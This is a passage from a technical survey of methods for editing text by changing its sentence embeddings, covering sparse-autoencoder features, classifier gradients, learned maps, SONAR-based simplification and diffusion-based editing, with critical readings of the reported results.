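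*Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) had earlier applied a similar idea to a text autoencoder, computing a dictionary of 2,000 directions for its 500-dimensional space. Lee trained twice on the embeddings of about 31 million English sentences from the MiniPile dataset. He tried dictionaries 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the size of the embedding, but got good results only with the smallest, which has about 8,000 features for the 1,024-dimensional model. He suspected that the larger ones needed different training settings, but had no time to find them.

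A high λ could permanently switch features off early in training. Lee reduced this problem by raising λ gradually from zero over the first quarter of the run. He judged a run partly by how often its features were active. A good run produced a group of moderately rare features that he could interpret, along with a large group that were almost never active and seemed to mean little.

### Labelling and scoring the features

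To label a feature, Lee gave GPT-4 up to 50 of the sentences that scored highest on it, along with some low-scoring ones, and asked what the high-scoring sentences had in common. GPT-4's labels tended to be too general, such as "Coherent, factual English sentences". He therefore had it estimate what share of the high-scoring sentences fit the label, and what share of the sentences where the feature was inactive did. The confidence score is the first share minus the second. A label that fits 95% of both groups scores 0, while one that fits 95% of the first and 5% of the second scores 0.9.

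The score agreed with Lee's impression of which training runs had gone well. But it uses only sentences with extreme values of a feature, and the feature can mean something else at moderate values. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) found a feature in a search model's embeddings that was active for the football club Ajax, a warship called Ajax and the Greek hero. If the 50 sentences that activated the feature most had all been about football, GPT-4 would have called it a football feature, and someone using it to move a text toward football might have produced a text about the warship instead.

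O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a stricter test. They trained sparse autoencoders on OpenAI embeddings of about 425,000 scientific abstracts. One language model wrote a label for each feature from five abstracts on which it was strongest, and another used the label to predict whether the feature would be active on six abstracts it had not seen. The median correlation between the second model's confidence and whether the feature was active was 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science and 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy, depending on the dictionary. Many of the labels therefore describe when a feature is active, but six abstracts per feature is a small test, and it doesn't show what happens when we change the feature's value.

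### One nautical edit, three ways

Lee tried three ways of editing a two-sentence description of his own work, pushing it toward a feature labelled "Nautical terms and situations". In the description, he says he researches how people will represent knowledge and do creative work with the help of "machine understanding of language", and that he prototypes software interfaces to help people become "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers".

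- **Addition** adds the feature's direction to the embedding, like the edits with labelled directions.
- **SAE intervention** encodes the embedding with the sparse autoencoder, changes the value of the nautical feature, and decodes. It then adds back the residual z − ẑ, the part of the original embedding that the sparse autoencoder failed to rebuild.
- **Feature gradients** starts from the result of addition and adjusts the embedding until its feature values are close to the wanted ones.

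| Method | Kept from the source | Lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Research into knowledge, creative work | Software and language disappear. Sailors and engineers make "more fragile and colorful vessels". |
| SAE intervention | Research into the representation of knowledge, software that helps people improve | Machine understanding of language becomes "ship work", and the thinkers and dreamers become navigators. |
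| Feature gradients | Research into knowledge, "thinkers and more prolific" | Software and language disappear. The author trains a crew, and the dreamers become swimmers. |

Lee thought addition lost much of the original phrasing, SAE intervention stayed closer to it, and feature gradients preserved it best while still expressing the theme clearly. The outputs only partly support this ranking. Of the source's 31 words, 10 remain in their original order after addition and 13 after each of the other two methods. SAE intervention also kept the mention of the software, arguably the most important fact in the second sentence, while feature gradients dropped it.

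All three outputs replace "I" with "she" or "her", a change unrelated to ships. Editing the same passage toward randomness also introduced a "she". The decoder may be the cause, since it was trained on encyclopedia articles, which seldom use the first person. Decoding the passage's unedited embedding would help settle this, but Lee doesn't give that reconstruction.

The strength of the edit may explain more of the losses. Lee lists another output for the same feature and passage, with the feature set to 2.0. It differs from all three in the table and describes "computer vision" helping ships and crews. In Bottleneck T5, an edit that strong can leave little of the original embedding.

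### Addition and SAE intervention are the same edit

Lee expected SAE intervention to give cleaner edits because the sparse autoencoder has learned to undo some of the interference between features. The algebra doesn't bear this out. If we change the value of feature i by α, decode, and add back the residual, we get

W_d(f + αeᵢ) + b_d + (z − ẑ) = ẑ + αwᵢ + z − ẑ = z + αwᵢ

where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The rebuilt embedding ẑ cancels, leaving exactly the formula for addition. O'Neill and colleagues point out the same equivalence for a version without the residual, in which the feature's direction is added to ẑ instead of z.

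The two methods can still differ in strength. Setting a feature to 2 adds 2 if the feature was inactive, but only 0.5 if it was already at 1.5. This difference is unlikely to matter here, because the nautical feature was presumably inactive in a passage about software. It seems more likely that Lee's addition code scales the direction differently, or that the two outputs differ by chance, since the sample code for Bottleneck T5 picks words at random. We can't tell which explanation is right from one output per method.

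### What feature gradients optimises

Feature gradients does something different. Let t be the list of wanted feature values, which is the original list with one value changed. The method looks for an embedding z′ that minimises the mean squared difference between its feature values, f(z′), and t:

z′ = argmin (1/m)‖f(z′) − t‖²

Here m is the number of features. Suppose adding the nautical direction also raises a "history" feature from 0 to 0.3. Gradient descent then moves the embedding in small steps that lower "history" while keeping the nautical value close to 2. Lee's code takes 500 steps by default. Adding the direction first matters because ReLU is flat below zero. A feature whose input is well below zero stays off after a tiny step, so gradient descent alone would get no signal to turn it on.

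The objective only includes information that the sparse autoencoder turns into features, so anything left in the residual can change without raising the loss.

The code Lee published doesn't quite match this description. Its target is a copy of an argument named `original_features`, and a comment describes that target as the thing to be edited. If the argument holds the unedited values, every step pulls the nautical feature back toward zero and undoes the edit. The output is full of ships, so presumably either other code had already put the wanted value into the argument, or the descent stopped before undoing the edit. The listing doesn't show which. The code also copies the original embedding but never uses the copy, so no term keeps the result close to the source.

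O'Neill and colleagues tested a similar method with an explicit target, in which feature i takes a new value and every other feature keeps its old one. They adjusted the feature values instead of the embedding, then decoded and re-encoded them with the sparse autoencoder to check the resulting values. Over ten steps, the error fell when they turned on an inactive feature, but not when they turned off an active one. This supports Lee's idea for adding a theme, though less so for removing one. Neither project counted how often the decoded text improved.

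After making hundreds of edits, Lee preferred addition for broad changes of topic, voice or style, and feature gradients for narrow ones, such as mentioning a specific number. His plausible explanation is that some interference is welcome in a broad edit, because a text about the sea should also mention crews and harbours, but not when someone only wants to add the number 12 to a sentence.

### Combined edits and French

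Because edits are vectors, an editor can add several at once. Lee combined the features for historical analysis, baking and nautical situations, and the same passage became one about Atlantic shipwrecks that led to modern "cake decorations" and a more sophisticated craft of "sailing and vanilla". The result is grammatical and includes all three themes, so the features can be combined. But after three edits little of the source remains, and the software, the machine understanding of language and the thinkers are gone.

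Another feature, set to 2.0, changed the passage into French. Lee was surprised that one direction could do this, since he had trained the model on data filtered mostly for English. The result, which he calls broken French, still mentions research, software and knowledge, but it adds game theory and literature and leaves the English word "theory" untranslated. The new subjects could come from interference, or from the decoder defaulting to common phrases because it was trained on little French.

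A smaller edit shows how easily a fluent result can hide lost content. Lee started with a heading that said edits in latent space are precise and coherent and "compose naturally", and turned it into a question about making precise changes. The question no longer mentions combining edits.

Lee acknowledges that he chose the examples, did not study the features or edit methods systematically, and based the labels only on the strongest activations. He also says that the method can't yet compete with prompting a larger model for general editing. He argues that successful edits are evidence that the features are real units of meaning and not just correlations. To establish that, we need to know how the features behave beyond a few selected texts.

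### Changing features in search

The most direct measurements come from search engines, where researchers can change a query's embedding and see which documents come back. O'Neill and colleagues took 50 research questions in each of their two fields. For each question, they set one active feature to zero and turned on an unrelated one. A language model then compared the search results from before and after the change and tried to pick the changed features from five options. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the question in words to make the same two changes.

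At a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the old and new queries, the feature edits were about 20% more accurate than the rewriting. This is good evidence that changing the features has a specific effect on which documents are near the query. But O'Neill and colleagues tested only features with very reliable labels, and a search engine only has to find the nearest documents, not produce a sentence with every name intact. Strong edits also often activated correlated features, the same interference that Lee describes.

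Shin and Kim set an "industrial safety" feature to zero in a query about updated safety guidelines. The top result, about safety and maintenance, fell to ninth, and sentences about changes to regulations rose. They write that zeroing a feature removes its concept without affecting other parts of the meaning, but they support this with examples and don't measure it. Their sparse autoencoder captures 93% of the variation in the embeddings but also contains the Ajax feature, so accurate reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee that each feature has a single meaning.

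### Whether another run finds the same features

If the features are real parts of the embedding, retraining the sparse autoencoder should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights between runs. For a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% had a close match in the second run. Many of the others were still easy to interpret, so a feature that is easy to interpret won't necessarily be found again.

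Lee's setup is probably more stable than that. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement in smaller dictionaries. They also found more in sparse autoencoders trained with his kind of penalty than in the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of stable features fell as the network kept more values, from about 64% with 64 values to 56% with 128 and almost none with 256.

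Features that don't recur across training runs also seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Substrings came up in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

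Even the unstable features jointly spanned a similar space from run to run, but each run divided that space differently. This would make a topic or a grammatical construction safer to edit than a fragment of spelling, whose direction may be one of many equally good ways to divide the same space. These three studies used the internal states of language models, so the exact percentages may not hold for text embeddings.

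### The case for real features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case for the features, using text embeddings. They assume that every embedding is a sum of a few "atomic" directions from a very large set. They prove that, if texts combine these directions in enough different ways, any smaller dictionary that still describes every embedding exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for a text.

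In their informal example, someone sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until they come across a tree with no sidewalk. Describing that tree takes "sidewalktree" and another word to cancel the sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been simpler.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom. Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained one should still find the most common ones. It recovers atom i if

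pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the total frequency of all atoms outside the m most common, m is the size of the dictionary, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, and rarer atoms pass the test. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

They tested this on embeddings of 90 million texts from two large models, one from Google and one from Nvidia, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

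This is consistent with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, because most features in a dictionary of 131,000 are rare, whereas Peng and colleagues start from a small dictionary and follow its features into larger ones. The features may also depend on the embedding model. The largest dictionaries for the two models had about 11,000 features, or roughly 8%, that were active on largely the same texts.

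The work also suggests why Lee's features interfered. In the dictionary of 4,096 features, one feature mixed the word "transform", electrical transformers, geometric transformations and the Transformers films, so pushing a text along its direction could bring in any of them. The largest dictionary had separate features for these meanings. The median cosine similarity among directions for words that begin with "a" was 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 features and 0.008 in one of about 131,000. If the directions have length 1, pushing a text by 2 along one of them would also move it along another with the median similarity, by 0.29 in the smaller dictionary and 0.016 in the larger.

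Enlarging the dictionary can make a general feature miss more words before it recovers. With 512 features, one feature was active for 96% of the test words beginning with "ab". With 2,048, the closest match to a general "a" feature was active for only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" feature was active instead and had absorbed part of the "a" direction. With 131,072, the general feature was back up to 95%. This splitting disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many features per text as the largest.

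Lee's dictionary of about 8,000 features is in the range where such mixtures would be common, although his embeddings and training differed. A larger dictionary with the right sparsity might reduce the side effects of his edits, but nobody in this work decoded an edited embedding into text, so this is untested.

### The case against

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, doubt that the usual tests can tell real features from arbitrary ones. They began with artificial data, where the true features are known. Each 100-dimensional vector combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and each sparse autoencoder had a dictionary of 3,200 entries, one for each true feature. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four autoencoder designs captured 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true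 features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

Almost all the features they did recover were among the most common. This agrees with the theory of Peng and colleagues, though the two groups draw opposite conclusions from it. Common features may be real and repeatable even if the dictionary as a whole is badly incomplete.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the internal states of two language models, with some of the weights fixed at or kept near random values. In one version the feature directions were random. In another they could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. On causal editing, which tests whether changing features has targeted effects on the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for full training.

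This undercuts Lee's argument that successful edits show the features to be real units of meaning. If nearly random directions pass an editing test as well as trained ones, then producing a convincing paragraph about ships is weak evidence that "nautical" is one of the parts the model builds its embeddings from. The direction may still be useful for adding ships to a text.

The second version still left considerable room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a chosen direction perpendicular to that point. It would also be hard to explain why separate dictionaries keep finding the same directions if the features were random. Korznikov and colleagues claim only that current tests are insufficient, not that the features are meaningless.

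A fair control for Prism would edit the same hundred passages along the nautical feature, along the mean difference between nautical and other texts, and along a direction from a partly random dictionary. If all three edits added ships and lost the same number of names and facts, the sparse autoencoder would have provided a convenient list of features to choose from but no extra precision.

A list of features found without labels is useful when nobody knows which attributes to look for, and *Position* (2025) argues that discovering unknown concepts is what sparse autoencoders are good for. Somebody who already wants shorter or gloomier text can collect examples and average their embeddings. Lee's July 2024 talk tends to support this view. Its prototype notebook uses features to find documents that share a concept, to combine concepts and to chart them over time. These uses require reading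 the features but not decoding an edited embedding.

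## Edits computed separately for each text

A fixed direction fails when different texts require different steps. For example, shortening one text might move its embedding by (1, 3), while shortening another moves it by (1, −3). A method that computes a separate step for each text could reach both shortened versions, provided the correct step can be predicted from each source embedding.

Researchers have tried several ways of computing a separate edit for each text since 2019. The training data ranges from 200 labelled examples per class to nearly half a million sentence pairs, and an edit can take from one pass through a small network to hundreds of steps.

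### Following a classifier's gradient

Wang, Hua and Wan (2019), in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, train a classifier to predict an attribute from an embedding, then use its gradient to choose the edit. The gradient gives the direction in which a small move would change the classifier's loss fastest. They want the nearest embedding that the classifier C assigns to the target label y′:

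z′ = argmin ‖z* − E(x)‖ subject to C(z*) = y′

Their algorithm approximates this in five steps:

1. Encode the source text as z and compute the classifier's loss L for the target label.
2. Step against the gradient: z* = z − η∇L.
3. If the classifier's output is within a set threshold of the target, decode z*.
4. Otherwise, shrink the step size η by a fixed factor and step again from the new point.
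5. If a set number of steps isn't enough, return to z and start again with a larger η.

The algorithm keeps edits small only by trying small steps first and stopping as soon as the prediction reaches the target. It does not measure the distance from z.

Whether each text gets its own direction depends on the classifier. If the classifier is linear and gives the target label probability p = σ(w·z + b), where σ is the sigmoid function, the gradient of −log p with respect to z is −(1−p)w. Every step then points along w, and only the strength of the edit varies between texts. The classifier that Wang and colleagues use has hidden layers, so its gradient can point in different directions for different texts.

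They trained the method on 450,000 sentences with sentiment labels and tested it on Yelp sentences averaging nine words. A separate classifier, run on the decoded text, found the requested sentiment in 95.4% of outputs. This check matters because researchers also use such gradients to fool classifiers with tiny, meaningless changes, which would have left the sentiment of the decoded text unchanged. BLEU was 24.6, compared with 22.8 for the best of eight earlier systems. BLEU here measures overlap with human rewrites, not with the source, so it can't be compared with the figures from Shen and colleagues.

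Human raters gave the Yelp outputs 3.6 out of 5 for sentiment, 3.5 for content and 3.8 for fluency. On Yelp, Wang and colleagues' method beat the earlier systems by only 0.2 or 0.3 of a point on each scale, though they call its lead wide.

They also varied the degree of change by allowing only one starting step size. As they increased it, "really good service and food" first became "very good food but service is terrible!" and then "bad service and food!" The intermediate version praises one thing and criticizes another, much like the midpoint between two restaurant reviews in SONAR.

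Another source sentence was about something that wasn't terrible but wasn't very good either. At a step size of 4, it became "very good and delicious", although there is no mention of food in the source. "Delicious" probably comes from the restaurant reviews in the training data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can pick up irrelevant biases in the data, or add phrases that fit the target attribute but serve no purpose.

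A classifier can also predict several attributes at once. One for beer reviews was trained on ratings for appearance, aroma, palate, taste and the beer overall. For each of the five, between 87% and 91% of outputs had the requested sentiment. However, the requested sentiment was always the same for all five, so the test doesn't show that a user could make a review criticise the aroma while still praising the taste.

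### Combining separate classifiers

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs*, train one small classifier per attribute and combine them when they edit. Their system, LatentOps, uses a variational autoencoder with 64-number embeddings and a GPT-2 decoder. They add the classifiers' losses to form an energy:

E(a|z) = −Σᵢ λᵢ log pᵢ(aᵢ|z)

Here, a is the list of wanted attributes, pᵢ is the probability that classifier i gives to the wanted value, and λᵢ is the weight of that attribute. The energy is low where every classifier gives the wanted value a high probability. Multiplying the autoencoder's reference distribution by e^(−E) gives a new distribution that favours points with low energy.

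To reach those points, Liu and colleagues borrow a sampling method from diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise. It uses an ordinary differential equation, a rule for how z changes from moment to moment:

dz = ½β(t) Σᵢ ∇E(aᵢ|z) dt

The schedule β(t) sets how fast z moves. Time runs backwards from T to 0, so dt is negative and z moves toward lower energy. The full equation also contains a term in z, but an equal and opposite term from the bell-shaped reference distribution cancels it. The process is a continuous version of the gradient steps in the 2019 method, with the gradients of several classifiers added together. For an edit, z starts at the source's embedding, and only this starting point ties the edited text to the source. No term in the equation pulls z back if it drifts away from familiar embeddings.

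Each sentiment or tense classifier needed only 200 labelled examples per class and had about 3,700 parameters. On Yelp, 95% of edits had the requested sentiment, with a BLEU of 54.0 against the source. That is far more overlap than Shen and colleagues found at similar success rates, but LatentOps has a much stronger decoder, so the sampling method may explain little of the difference.

LatentOps also decodes 20 points around the edited embedding and picks one output based on whether it has the target attribute and on its BLEU score. With only two candidates, success fell to 75% and BLEU to 51.1. Choosing helps because some candidates change only part of the sentence. In one source sentence, the reviewer says the food was pretty bad and they would not go there again. In two of the candidates, the reviewer calls the food pretty good but still would not return.

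Liu and colleagues also applied three edits in sequence to formal, positive reviews:

| Edits so far | Informal | Negative | Present tense | BLEU with the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | 85% | 7% | 7% | 64.2 |
| Informal, negative | 75% | 92% | 7% | 42.1 |
| Informal, negative, present tense | 61% | 83% | 74% | 20.7 |

In the best cases, each edit changed very little. "The flowers and prices were great" gained an "and" at the start and an exclamation mark, then "great" became "terrible", then "were" became "are". But on average, later edits partly undid earlier ones, even though each step was computed separately for each text. An edit can also invent content, as when LatentOps made the one-word review "horrible" formal by turning it into "service is completely horrible". Liu and colleagues tested only single sentences and warn that the results may not carry over to longer texts.

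### Training a network to make the move

Instead of searching for a new embedding each time, a network can learn to predict it. Mai, Pappas and colleagues (2020), in *Plug and Play Autoencoders for Conditional Text Generation*, do this with a method called Emb2Emb. It leaves the encoder and decoder unchanged and learns a map Φ from the source embedding to the edited one. A single layer of the map computes

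Φ(z) = z + Vσ(Wz)

where V and W are learned matrices and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The second term is the step for this particular text. If it came out the same for every z, this would be an ordinary edit along a fixed direction.

The training loss has two parts:

L = L_task + λL_adv

With matched sentence pairs, the task loss is the cosine distance between Φ(z) and the embedding of the target sentence. Without pairs, it is a weighted sum of a classifier's loss on the target attribute and the cosine distance between Φ(z) and the source embedding. A second loss, L_adv, discourages the map Φ from producing embeddings in empty regions of the latent space, where the decoder has not been trained. As in an adversarial autoencoder, it uses a discriminator, which here distinguishes the encoder's embeddings from the map's. The loss is L_adv = −log D(Φ(z)), where D is the discriminator's estimate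 of the probability that an embedding came from the encoder.

Mai and colleagues compared this method with a fixed vector and with classifier gradients, using the same type of autoencoder and asking each method to turn negative Yelp reviews positive. These are the settings at which each method changed the sentiment most often:

| Method | Judged positive | BLEU with the source | Added time per edit |
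|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean difference | 96.8% | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Classifier gradient | 94.9% | 10.8 | 70 |
| Learned map | 87.1% | 22.1 | 1 |
| Learned map, then gradient | 93.1% | 18.1 | 2,820 |

The added time is measured relative to the learned map and excludes encoding and decoding. Some of the difference in BLEU reflects differences in success rate. But when Mai and colleagues varied the strength of each method, the map gave a clearly better trade-off between BLEU and success rate than the fixed vector. The classifier gradient did nearly as well as the map but took 70 times as long.

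This is the most direct evidence here that a fixed direction loses content that a text-specific edit can keep, but it doesn't prove that the texts needed different directions. The map was also trained to keep its output close to the source and among real embeddings, while the fixed vector is the difference between two averages. A single vector trained with the same losses might have narrowed the gap.

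The overlap is also low for every method. Wang and colleagues had used gradients with a stronger autoencoder, but this comparison used a small recurrent network, so the decoder may limit the results in all four rows.

The map can be trained on fewer labels than the main experiment used. When Mai and colleagues trained the autoencoder on all the reviews but the map on labels for only 10% of them, the trade-off was close to that of the fully labelled version.

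Mai and colleagues also tested Emb2Emb on sentence simplification, using 296,402 pairs of ordinary and simplified sentences. It reached a BLEU score of 34.7, compared with 23.3 for the best conventional model with the same single-vector bottleneck. They note that models without the bottleneck do much better.

### Simplifying sentences in SONAR

*Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (Shardlow, 2025) repeated the idea with SONAR, which reconstructs text far better than those early networks. Shardlow first decoded unedited embeddings to check that reconstruction preserves complexity. For 2,000 sentences from ASSET, a simplification dataset, the average reading grade went from 11.25 to 11.18. The reconstructions scored 0.92 against the originals on BLEURT, a learned measure of meaning and fluency. Any large loss after an edit should therefore come mainly from moving the embedding.

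The editing network has one hidden layer between its 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs. Shardlow trained it on the embeddings of about 488,000 sentence pairs, nearly all matched automatically between English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia. Training minimized the squared distance between the network's output and the embedding of the simpler sentence. The version he tested has 4.2 million parameters and was trained on a single GPU. SONAR needed no further training.

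He compared the results with those of GPT-3.5 and a conventional simplifier based on MUSS. MedEASi is a set of medical sentences that he kept out of training. LENS is a learned score of simplification quality.

| Test | Original | Human references | SONAR edit | MUSS | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET, reading grade | 11.7 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| ASSET, BLEURT | | | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
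| ASSET, LENS | | | 49.7 | 64.6 | 71.7 |
| MedEASi, reading grade | 13.7 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| MedEASi, BLEURT | | | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| MedEASi, LENS | | | 27.5 | 37.8 | 47.3 |

On ASSET, the SONAR edit came closer to the references' reading grade than either competitor, but it lost content and scored much worse on every measure that compares the output with the references. The reading grade depends only on the lengths of words and sentences, so a short sentence made of short words scores well even if it is false.

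SARI, the usual score for simplification, can hide the same loss because it averages separate scores for the words a system adds, keeps and deletes. On MedEASi, the SONAR edit and MUSS had nearly equal SARI scores, 35.0 and 35.1. The edit scored much lower than MUSS for keeping the right words (26.5 against 44.1), but its higher deletion score (76.6 against 58.8) made up for this.

Some of the English outputs are good. A sentence saying that the drug dextromethorphan "occurs as a white powder" in its pure form came out almost unchanged. Another sentence, which described Uranus's moon Ophelia as an elongated object, came out describing it as a large one.

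The network's error suggests why details get lost. On validation sentences, its output differed from the target embedding by about 0.006 per coordinate (the square root of the reported loss). Kersting and colleagues found that random noise of about 0.001 per coordinate was enough to change dollar figures in a SONAR sentence. A sentence can be simplified well in many ways, so an output that differs from the reference isn't always wrong, but the network is not nearly precise enough to guarantee that numbers will stay the same.

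In Shardlow's tests, using 16 times as many parameters reduced the typical error by only 12%, though he suspects that a larger network would help. The design may matter more than the size. Unlike Emb2Emb, this network has no shortcut that adds the source embedding to the output, so it has to learn to copy everything that shouldn't change. It also has no discriminator to keep its outputs among real embeddings.

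Training with squared error also causes a problem when similar texts can be edited in different ways, because the network learns to predict the average edit. Suppose editors simplify half of a group of similar sentences by dropping a clause, which moves the embedding by (1, 3), and the other half by replacing hard words, which moves it by (1, −3). If the source embedding doesn't indicate which edit they will choose, the network minimises its loss by predicting (1, 0), the same step a mean-difference direction would give. Computing a separate step for each text therefore helps only to the extent that the source determines the right step.

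Shardlow trained the network only on English, but he could apply it to German and Spanish by changing a language setting because SONAR puts many languages in one space. On German web text, the network scored 0.47 on BLEURT and 37.2 on SARI, somewhat above the SARI of 34.8 that an earlier study reported for a model trained on German. On Spanish clinical-trial announcements, it scored 0.27 on BLEURT and 26.0 on SARI.

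He suggests that the transfer may work better for German because German is more closely related to English, but says he lacks the data to test this. The subject matter could also explain some of the gap, since the Spanish texts are medical and the edit did worse on medical English than on ASSET.

Some German outputs contain serious errors despite the better scores. One source text says that Google had put 17 important museums and galleries online more than a year earlier. The output says that Google put more than a thousand art museums around the world online 17 years ago. Another output repeats the phrase "to explore nature" three times.

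A Spanish sentence describes women who are not willing to abstain from sex with men or use suitable contraception until day 140 of a study. After the edit, it describes women who are willing to use contraception until "40 days of pregnancy". Shardlow observed that the method works best on short sentences with few names, but did not test whether the outputs help readers.

He also did not try adding the average difference between simple and complex embeddings to each text's embedding, which would have shown how much the network gains from computing a separate edit for each text. The study shows that a small network can move embeddings toward simpler language, but not that it does this better than a fixed direction would.

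### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models offer another way to keep an edited embedding among real ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *EdiText*, use a text autoencoder that represents each text by 32 vectors of 64 numbers. During training, they mix each representation x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √γₜ x₀ + √(1−γₜ) ε

As the step number t rises from 0 to 250, γ falls toward zero, leaving almost only noise. A network learns to recover x₀ from the noisy version, given a label such as "positive" or "negative". To generate new text, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

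EdiText's coarse edit adds only part of the noise to a source text, then removes it using the target label. Much of the source remains if the noising stops at step 125, but if it continues to step 225, the network generates nearly everything anew. The noise removes fine details first, so a hotel's name is likely to disappear before the fact that the text is about a hotel.

The coarse control is abrupt. In a test on making toxic text harmless, BLEU with the source was 72.9 when the noise stopped at step 125, 34.7 at step 175, 7.6 at step 200 and 0.9 at step 225. Lee and colleagues therefore added a fine edit based on self-conditioning, in which the network receives its previous estimate of x₀ as an extra input. For the first part of the process, they replace that estimate with the source's representation. Generation starts from pure noise, but this input keeps drawing it toward the source.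 Ending the replacement earlier allows a bigger edit, and a user can also combine the two controls.

The sentiment tests used the Enron emails, a public collection of corporate messages. ParaGuide is an earlier system that steers a diffusion model with a classifier. Qwen2.5-0.5B is a small language model that received the request as an instruction. BERTScore measures how similar a text is in meaning to the source, and an identical text scores 1.

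| Method | Made positive | BERTScore | Made negative | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdiText coarse, step 175 | 56% | 0.926 | 61% | 0.926 |
| EdiText coarse, step 200 | 77% | 0.879 | 79% | 0.881 |
| EdiText coarse, step 225 | 90% | 0.846 | 86% | 0.843 |
| EdiText fine, hint until step 25 | 60% | 0.916 | 73% | 0.900 |
| ParaGuide, medium strength | 80% | 0.881 | 69% | 0.849 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60% | 0.881 | 72% | 0.879 |

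EdiText was better than ParaGuide at making emails negative, but ParaGuide at medium strength was slightly better at making them positive than EdiText's coarse edit at step 200. EdiText's clearest advantage is its range, from light changes to almost complete replacement.

People rated how well the negative versions preserved the content of the originals. EdiText averaged 2.78 out of 5, Qwen 2.54 and ParaGuide 1.46, all below the middle of the scale. The uncertainty ranges for EdiText and Qwen overlap, and EdiText was at its mildest setting, which changed the sentiment less often than Qwen did.

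EdiText needs labelled texts and a diffusion model trained on them, so each new attribute requires more training. An edit can take more than 200 passes through the network. The model learns to generate texts with an attribute, and the editing method reuses that ability. Lee and colleagues point out that the model is never trained on editing.

Work on latent diffusion for text has continued in 2026, mostly for generation. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) trains the encoder, diffusion model and decoder together, and reports better results than other recent diffusion language models at 2 to 13 times their speed. *TextLDM* (2026) identifies the quality of the latent representation as the main bottleneck, and continues a text as well as ordinary language models trained under the same conditions. Better latent spaces could also help editing, but editing, unlike generation,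 requires preserving the facts in an existing text.

*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) adds a sentiment direction, computed from Yelp reviews, to the final latent vectors of a diffusion model, ELF. Small moves left most of the decoder's word choices unchanged. Larger moves could produce the target sentiment, but only by losing many of the original words. A second test replaced this direction with the decoder's gradient toward positive words. When the gradient was applied only at the positions with the most evidence of sentiment, almost all the word choices stayed the same, so moving each text in its own direction evidently does not guarantee a useful edit.

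*TimpaTeks* (Diandaru, Elshabrawy and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of the text unchanged. It uses a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens instead of denoising an embedding. The method compares how likely each token is under a prompt for the original and a prompt for the target, uses the change to decide which tokens to mask, and regenerates those. The other tokens stay exactly the same, which no edit through a single-vector bottleneck can guarantee. However, the method has no embedding to move or direction to measure.

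### What a fixed direction still offers

The methods that edit embeddings differ most in what they need for a new attribute and for each edit:

| Method | For a new attribute | For each edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | Two groups of example texts | One vector addition |
| Classifier gradient | Labelled texts and a small classifier | Repeated gradient steps |
| LatentOps | About 200 labels per class and a small classifier | Solving an equation, then choosing among 20 outputs |
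| Emb2Emb | Labelled texts or sentence pairs, and a trained map | One pass through the map |
| SONAR simplification | About 488,000 sentence pairs and a trained network | One pass through the network |
| EdiText | Labelled texts and a trained diffusion model | 250 denoising steps, or fewer for a coarse edit |

A fixed direction is the same for every text, so a person can examine it before using it. Its dot product with a "negative" direction shows how much a length edit will also change sentiment, and subtracting the overlap corrects every later edit. Subtracting αv after an edit also restores the original embedding exactly, if the model doesn't rescale the edited one. A trained map computes a different edit for each text, so it can't be checked or reversed in these ways. It might shorten restaurant reviews by deleting adjectives and hospital notes by deleting dosages, and checking a hundred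 reviews would not reveal the problem with the notes.

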